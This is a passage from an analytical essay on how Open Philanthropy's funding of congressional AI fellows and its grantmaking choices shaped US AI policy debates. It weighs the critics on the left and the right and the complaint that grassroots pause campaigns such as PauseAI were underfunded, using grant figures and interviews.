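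This is a sensible rule, and the reason for it also applies to the Anthropic shares. But the announcement covers equity received "going forward" and doesn't mention those shares, which the couple bought themselves. A stake worth billions in one of the largest AI companies could damage the credibility of the policy work more easily than a future stake in a small biosecurity company could.

### Attention to present harms

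Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried more about what Congress would neglect than about who profited. She told Politico that the focus on extinction was "almost like a caricature" of the problems people were actually facing, such as biased systems, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-authored the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called that focus "speculative science fiction". He said Congress pays attention to a technology only briefly, so lawmakers who spend that time on distant dangers may never get to the present ones.

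RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. That is true, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, which has far less time for the subject than analysts do.

Politico didn't report any bill or hearing on present harms that lost its place to one on extinction, and his argument needs such an example. Some of its reporting is evidence against the argument. Raji herself attended the September forum, and civil rights groups held their own briefing at the Capitol that month with Senator Cory Booker. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about chips and research, which has little to do with extinction. However, the critics were clearly outspent, and attention could shift without anyone formally dropping a bill.

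Venkatasubramanian also asked what the claims of catastrophe were based on. The objection was stronger in 2023, before AI agents coordinated real cyberattacks in 2026. The attacks make loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, though they don't show that extinction is likely.

### Who would gain from licensing

Raji thought licensing would help the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, because few others could afford to comply. Levine disagreed, saying that rules for the most advanced models would put "unique hurdles and costs" on companies with vast resources, while smaller developers building less dangerous systems would be exempt.

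They were talking about different competitors. If a license cost $20 million and only models that cost more than $100 million to train needed one, a start-up spending $5 million on training would pay nothing for a license, as Levine said, and would gain a little against its larger rivals. A challenger spending $200 million to catch up with the leaders would pay a tenth of its training budget for the license, while a leader spending $2 billion would pay a hundredth. Licensing could therefore help small companies and still protect the leaders from the rivals most likely to threaten them.

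How much licensing protected the leading companies would depend on where Congress set the threshold and how much discretion it gave the licensing agency. Alstott wanted licensing to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, which would have made the effect on competition hard to avoid. Limiting proliferation is reasonable if the systems are dangerous, but it means fewer companies build them.

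The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman favoured it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". If Open Philanthropy's grantees were promoting licensing to benefit Anthropic, they were promoting a policy that one of its founders had publicly rejected.

The campaign against strict rules for advanced models also came partly from large companies. Politico's 2024 follow-up, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loosely coordinated effort led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Some lawmakers became less keen on such rules. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had been "freaked out" by the most advanced systems in 2023, by 2024 co-chaired the House's AI task force and was unconvinced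 that Congress needed to crack down on them. Any control that Open Philanthropy's network may have had over Washington in October 2023 was short-lived.

### Fellows paid for by technology companies

Seven weeks after the original article, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* on another group of congressional fellows. The AAAS, the science association that Levine and Zwetsloot had cited as a precedent for Horizon, had placed six AI specialists in Congress as a "rapid response cohort", with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

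In both programmes, a nonprofit stands between the donors and the fellows, who help lawmakers with a subject the donors care about. But the companies behind the AAAS cohort sell the products that Congress was considering regulating, so their financial interest is direct and obvious. Open Philanthropy's interest was indirect, through Moskovitz's shares and its staff's personal connections. Stretton's phrase about the AI industry inserting its staffers fits the AAAS cohort better than Horizon.

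Open Philanthropy had the clearer policy agenda, however, and its programme was larger. Five competing companies may want different things from Congress, while a single funder with one main worry about AI can support the same position in several institutions at once. Which programme is more worrying depends on whether the concern is corporate profit, which applies more to the AAAS cohort, or a single donor's ideas, which applies more to Horizon.

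Companies also have other ways to reach staff. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than four times what Good Ventures is known to have granted that year for the first fellowship and Horizon combined. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin that year to meet executives and lobbyists from companies such as Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The companies wanted Congress to override state AI rules. Spending alone understates Horizon's access, since a fellowship lasts a year and a trip only a few days, but the industry clearly had access too.

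### Attacks from the right

The critics in Politico's first article mostly wanted Congress to regulate AI companies more, or at least sooner. Later critics on the right used much of the same material for other purposes.

The Washington Examiner focused on export controls, which many effective altruists support to keep advanced chips from China. It found Horizon profiles of two fellows, one on the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had done work "supporting export controls" and one who researched them at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill.

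The two profiles connect fellows to a specific policy more directly than anything Politico published about Congress in 2023. But they don't show that the fellows changed anyone's mind, since many national security conservatives support export controls for their own reasons. Banks's office didn't say whether its fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some.

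By September 2026 the attacks had moved from the fellows to the whole network of AI safety groups. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. Bass made a broader claim, that Anthropic's rising value pays for groups that frighten the public and for evaluators who would then help to regulate the industry. He said METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was on Anthropic's payroll. Even if he is right about the shares, a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic stock isn't a payment from Anthropic, and the foundation could choose to fund work that hurts the company.

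The Trump administration joined in that month. Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini explained that the administration wanted to avoid regulating AI because it feared losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market, and that discrediting effective altruism was a way to discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation.

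Raji and Venkatasubramanian had feared that talk of extinction would spare companies from rules they ought to face, while administration officials feared it would lead to rules they wanted to prevent. Both groups object to effective altruism's influence in Washington, but they disagree about whether Congress should regulate the companies.

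## The complaint that grassroots pause campaigns were shut out

Pause advocates share Open Philanthropy's fear of catastrophe but think it backed the wrong people to prevent one. Their two best-known groups, PauseAI and PauseAI US, have separate leaders. PauseAI is an international network with volunteers in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US is an American group founded by Holly Elmore, who spent a decade organising and doing research within effective altruism. Both groups campaign through protests, letters and meetings with politicians for a treaty that halts work on the most advanced AI until people know how to control it.

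### Why insiders might need a movement

Da Rui and Fournes give the fullest version of the argument in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry her own government is courting, and no voter has ever written to her about the subject. If she had received six months of letters first, the same briefing might have persuaded her to act. On this view, better experts and briefings can't fix the problem, because what's missing is pressure from voters.

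If Muehlhauser was right that political will is what's missing, someone other than the specialists in government offices has to create it, because those specialists can only achieve what politicians are willing to do.

At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. She may have meant the request sincerely, but politicians also say this to visitors they like and don't plan to help.

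da Rui and Fournes also argue from timing. A shock can open a brief period in which laws that seemed impossible become possible, and only a movement that already exists can use it. Watney makes nearly the same argument for having experts and draft legislation ready in advance. It is hard to see why it should hold for legislative drafters and not for organisers, since both take years to train.

The case is weakest on flexibility. Da Rui and Fournes say a pause is only an instrument and that they would back a better one if it appeared. They also say that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. Thousands of people who joined to demand a pause might not follow their leaders to a new demand. A campaign built around licensing would have the same problem. PauseAI answers that voters who care about catastrophic risk would help pass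 any serious safety law, which is plausible as long as those voters don't reject smaller laws as a sell-out.

Finally, critics argue that a dominant funder's refusal does more damage than the missing grant, because other donors may read it as a verdict and ambitious people go where the jobs are. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, said that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that others could correct its blind spots. The effect on careers is fairly easy to see. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, counted more than ten programmes that train people for AI safety research and none that train them to go directly into advocacy.

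The effect on donors is less clear. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), a private donor listed PauseAI US among his top candidates. He wrote that he treated Open Philanthropy's funding as only weak to moderate evidence, and that he knew of no strategy it had explicitly blacklisted. A donor who publishes his reasoning is probably more independent than most.

### Where the money went

PauseAI US, which had a staff of three, planned to spend about $440,000 in 2026 and hoped to raise $1 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $409 million. PauseAI US's budget was about a thousandth of that, and its fundraising goal about a quarter of one per cent. The $11.8 million grant that launched Horizon was almost 27 times PauseAI US's planned spending for the year.

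The comparison rules out cost as the reason for giving PauseAI US nothing, but it doesn't show how much the group should have received, because three people couldn't have spent $11.8 million well. The request wasn't too small to consider either, since Manifund lists Coefficient Giving grants as small as $12,000.

Other funders supported pause groups. The most important is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, in 2026, also for Moskovitz. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant to Elmore's group from another nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Moskovitz also gave $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, according to the institute's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*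 (2026).

| Recipient | Donor or funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (international) | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $1,017,000 |
| PauseAI (international) | Moskovitz, through the same fund, 2026 | $480,000 |
| PauseAI's German branch | Tallinn, through the same fund, 2026 | $38,000 |
| PauseAI US | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | $200,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $288,000 |
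| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Moskovitz, reported in 2026 | $10,000,000 |

"Shut out" therefore does not accurately describe the whole field in 2026. The two awards to the international PauseAI total about $1.5 million, more than twice what the network had spent in its first three years. Da Rui and Fournes had expected the network to run out of money in October, and the fund published its recommendations just before then, on 30 September.

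The complaint is much stronger for the years before that, when even the funder most open to advocacy preferred lobbyists to grassroots campaigns. That funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists no grant to any PauseAI group in its 2024 and 2025 rounds, though Elmore says PauseAI US received several of its smaller, faster grants. Over those two years Tallinn gave about $3.4 million through the fund to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a professional advocacy group.

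None of the grants in the table came from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's public grants are evidence against the broader complaint that it refused to fund any advocacy. The former Center for AI Policy employee found one large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington on both present harms and catastrophic risks. The employee found no other grants to groups of that legal type, but the public record is incomplete. Manifund names a $160 million grant that Coefficient Giving announced and then left out of its database.

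The employee was 90% confident that between 1% and 15% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, and someone familiar with the field's funding gave a best guess of 2.5%. American tax law explains part of this low share. Groups that mainly lobby usually register as 501(c)(4) organisations, whose donors get no tax deduction and which many foundations can't easily fund. But tax law can't explain the treatment of PauseAI US, which was applying for ordinary charitable status and could take charitable donations through Manifund while it waited. Open Philanthropy also had an affiliated action fund for non-charitable money.

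*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as "very underfunded" in late November. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and the groups wrote most of the article's descriptions of themselves, so the view is informed but comes from an interested party. Humans in Control received $23,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round.

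Dependence on one funder has eased. Based on totals from Manifund's table, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed funders' giving in 2025 and should supply about 54% in 2026. The table counts some money twice. It also includes the OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder for 2026, which is unlikely to fund people who protest outside OpenAI. Without that foundation, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is about 62%.

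### Elmore's two explanations

Elmore has explained Open Philanthropy's refusal in two ways, and they need different evidence.

In 2023 she said that many effective altruist institutions wouldn't fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so could reduce their influence with the AI companies. A funder that hopes to persuade companies to adopt safety policies could, without any dishonesty, avoid paying for protests outside their offices for that reason. Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board and his praise for the companies' voluntary policies are both consistent with this motive. But they show only that Open Philanthropy could have had it, and nobody has produced an email or a rejection letter that gives it as the reason.

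She later made a far more serious charge. In a fundraising appeal for 2026, she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, that it had lied to her, and that she now knew it had done so to serve Anthropic's interests. She didn't quote the reasons, name the person who gave them or explain how she had learned the motive. Open Philanthropy does have ties to Anthropic, but those ties don't prove that anyone lied to her in 2023.

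Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy wasn't working on Anthropic's behalf. Muehlhauser said his team funded groups whose proposals the leading companies mostly opposed, which would be an odd way to help Anthropic. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and both funded PauseAI in 2026, so a stake in the company evidently doesn't stop a donor from supporting a pause campaign. But their decisions in 2026 don't prove what Open Philanthropy's staff were thinking in 2023.

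The 2026 grants fit Elmore's first explanation more easily. When Moskovitz gives through someone else's fund, the staff who deal with the companies don't have to defend the grant. That arrangement would suit a donor who wanted a pause campaign to exist and wanted his main grantmaker to stay out of it. The same pattern would also appear if Coefficient Giving's staff simply thought less of PauseAI than the other fund's advisers did.

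Muehlhauser's warning about reading motives into rejections applies here too. As a commenter on Elmore's appeal noted, a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a near miss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund turned down PauseAI US in its main round in 2024 while funding the Center for AI Policy, so Open Philanthropy wasn't the only funder to consider Elmore's group and reject it. Elmore could answer that Tallinn's fund had the same bias, but would then have to explain why the fund later gave more than a million dollars to the international network.

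### Replies from within effective altruism

Most of the people who argued with Elmore under her appeal didn't defend Open Philanthropy. Several objected to how she addressed them. She had told readers that they had lost the plot, that they were "tedious to deal with" and that she was already beating them in argument. One of the people she accused of threatening to withdraw support had worked with a member of her staff on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress. Another commenter thought her bluntness would attract people tired of effective altruism's manners.

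Tone matters to a funder because it affects whether a leader can hold a coalition together. But it doesn't affect whether a pause is wise, and people who believe an industry may kill everyone will sometimes be rude.

Others wanted evidence of results. One asked what PauseAI had won, at what cost, and why it was so confident without such figures. Elmore objected to such questions, saying that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the strategy. She has a point, because turnout depends partly on money and support, and a funder that withholds both can't treat low turnout as an independent test. But the same reasoning would excuse any campaign that failed to grow, and at some stage a mass movement has to attract people its founders don't already know.

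The thread also shows that not all effective altruists rejected her. PauseAI US had ranked very well in the previous year's vote on which charities should share a donation fund, though it narrowly missed receiving a share. When it ran short of money at the end of 2024, one supporter gave it $90,000.

### The lobbying group that closed

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for a licensing law and spoke openly about catastrophe, but it was not a protest group. It is therefore a useful test of whether funders disliked protests in particular or outspoken advocacy of any kind.

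In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. They say offices accepted their edits to three draft bills, including one that widened the powers of a safety office. The organization then ran out of money. The former employee says of its impact, "we don't really know".

The same employee at first believed that funders opposed advocacy, but later came to the milder view that they set the bar for it too high. People who knew the funders said the group's own failings mattered more. It had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding staff members to disagreements over direction. Nobody the employee spoke to thought the group had done net harm, though funders often cite harm as the danger of advocacy.

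Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, complained that no funder had ever told him what success would look like, such as how many bills the group should have changed for $2 million or how many meetings it should have held. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could read the scoring rules in advance. He wrote that with clear targets, he might have turned the work down and saved everyone the money.

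A points system suits homelessness services better than lobbying, since a county can count the apartments a charity provides, while a lobbying group paid by the meeting would have an incentive to hold meetings whether or not they were useful. But Green-Lowe also wanted funders to write down their reasons whenever they departed from their criteria, and that would work for lobbying too. Written reasons would also have made it much easier to check what Open Philanthropy told Elmore.

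### The census of grantmakers

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because they were researchers themselves. In 2025 he went through the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of grantmaking staff at five large AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including a job persuading others to adopt a position. He found one clear case. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with slight experience as 15% each, for a total of five. He counted 19 researchers in a similar way, almost four for every advocate.

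The exact ratio of researchers to advocates depends on his weights. It would fall to about two to one if all five borderline cases were counted as full experts in advocacy and rise to nearly nine to one if they were all counted as researchers, so researchers outnumber advocates either way.

Green-Lowe thinks funders favor research because their staff have research backgrounds, but a funder that had already chosen research for good reasons would also hire researchers to assess it. He also excluded time at think tanks from advocacy experience, couldn't count the anonymous advisers that one funder uses, and was writing soon after Open Philanthropy had turned his group down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does fit his explanation, since it had backed his group and he rated its staff above average in political experience.

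Some of the borderline cases were job openings. Longview Philanthropy, one of the five funders, advertised for a *US AI Policy Grantmaker* and invited applications from people who had worked in congressional offices, campaigns or advocacy organisations. It would also accept experience in AI policy at a think tank, so the person hired could easily have been another researcher.

### What the campaigns can show

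PauseAI US had more than 15 local groups by 2025 and reported over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. In autumn 2024 its organiser in Washington, Felix De Simone, visited 16 congressional offices in about three months and said many had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI. Its volunteers also learned how to call and write to California legislators about the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

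These figures measure effort and don't show whether it changed any outcome. The California legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it, but any claim that the callers influenced either decision would be guesswork. De Simone's meetings do suggest that professional advocates hadn't reached every office by 2024, which weakens the argument that grassroots groups would only repeat insiders' work.

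The international network ran a campaign across 12 national groups and held a 300-person march in London, which da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest to date. They rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. The march showed commitment, but 300 people is a small turnout in a city of nine million. The campaign and march are still a respectable result for under $600,000 over three years, and a larger budget might have produced a larger march.

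The Center for AI Policy's three accepted edits are the closest thing in this dispute to a documented change in legislation, and they came from professional lobbying. The former employee also looked into research on whether citizens change anything by contacting their legislators, and found weak evidence with some signs of an effect. Open Philanthropy could reasonably have called grassroots campaigning unproven in 2023, but it could have said the same of placing fellows in Congress, which it funded.

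### The danger of a backlash

Outsiders may judge a campaign by its wildest members, a risk that fellowships mostly don't face. Elmore says she expelled the founders of another group, Stop AI, from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. In the discussion of her appeal, a commenter blamed PauseAI for disrupting a talk and shouting that the speaker was a murderer, then corrected the comment because the protesters were from Stop AI. If readers who follow the subject closely confuse the two groups, a senator's staff probably will too.

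da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI will not ally with anyone it expects to foster violence. According to Manifund, the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds refuses to work with people who advocate violence and doesn't want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. The fund still recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI under that policy. A funder worried about backlash can evidently screen campaigns one by one instead of avoiding all of them.

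Large donations can also make a grassroots campaign easier to attack. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026) criticised a group called Irreplaceable for offering $2,000 a week to work on an "ostensibly grassroots" campaign, and noted that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety. The article is hostile, and paying organisers is normal. But Politico had already run a story about Open Philanthropy's funding of Horizon, and funding a street protest would have been easier to criticise. Elmore thinks PauseAI US is probably healthier for having many funders. That is a decent reason for a billionaire's foundation to provide only a small share of a movement's budget, but not a reason to provide nothing.

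The fear that people lose credibility by calling for an AI slowdown is now much less convincing. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Neither the protesters nor the insiders have shown that they caused this change.
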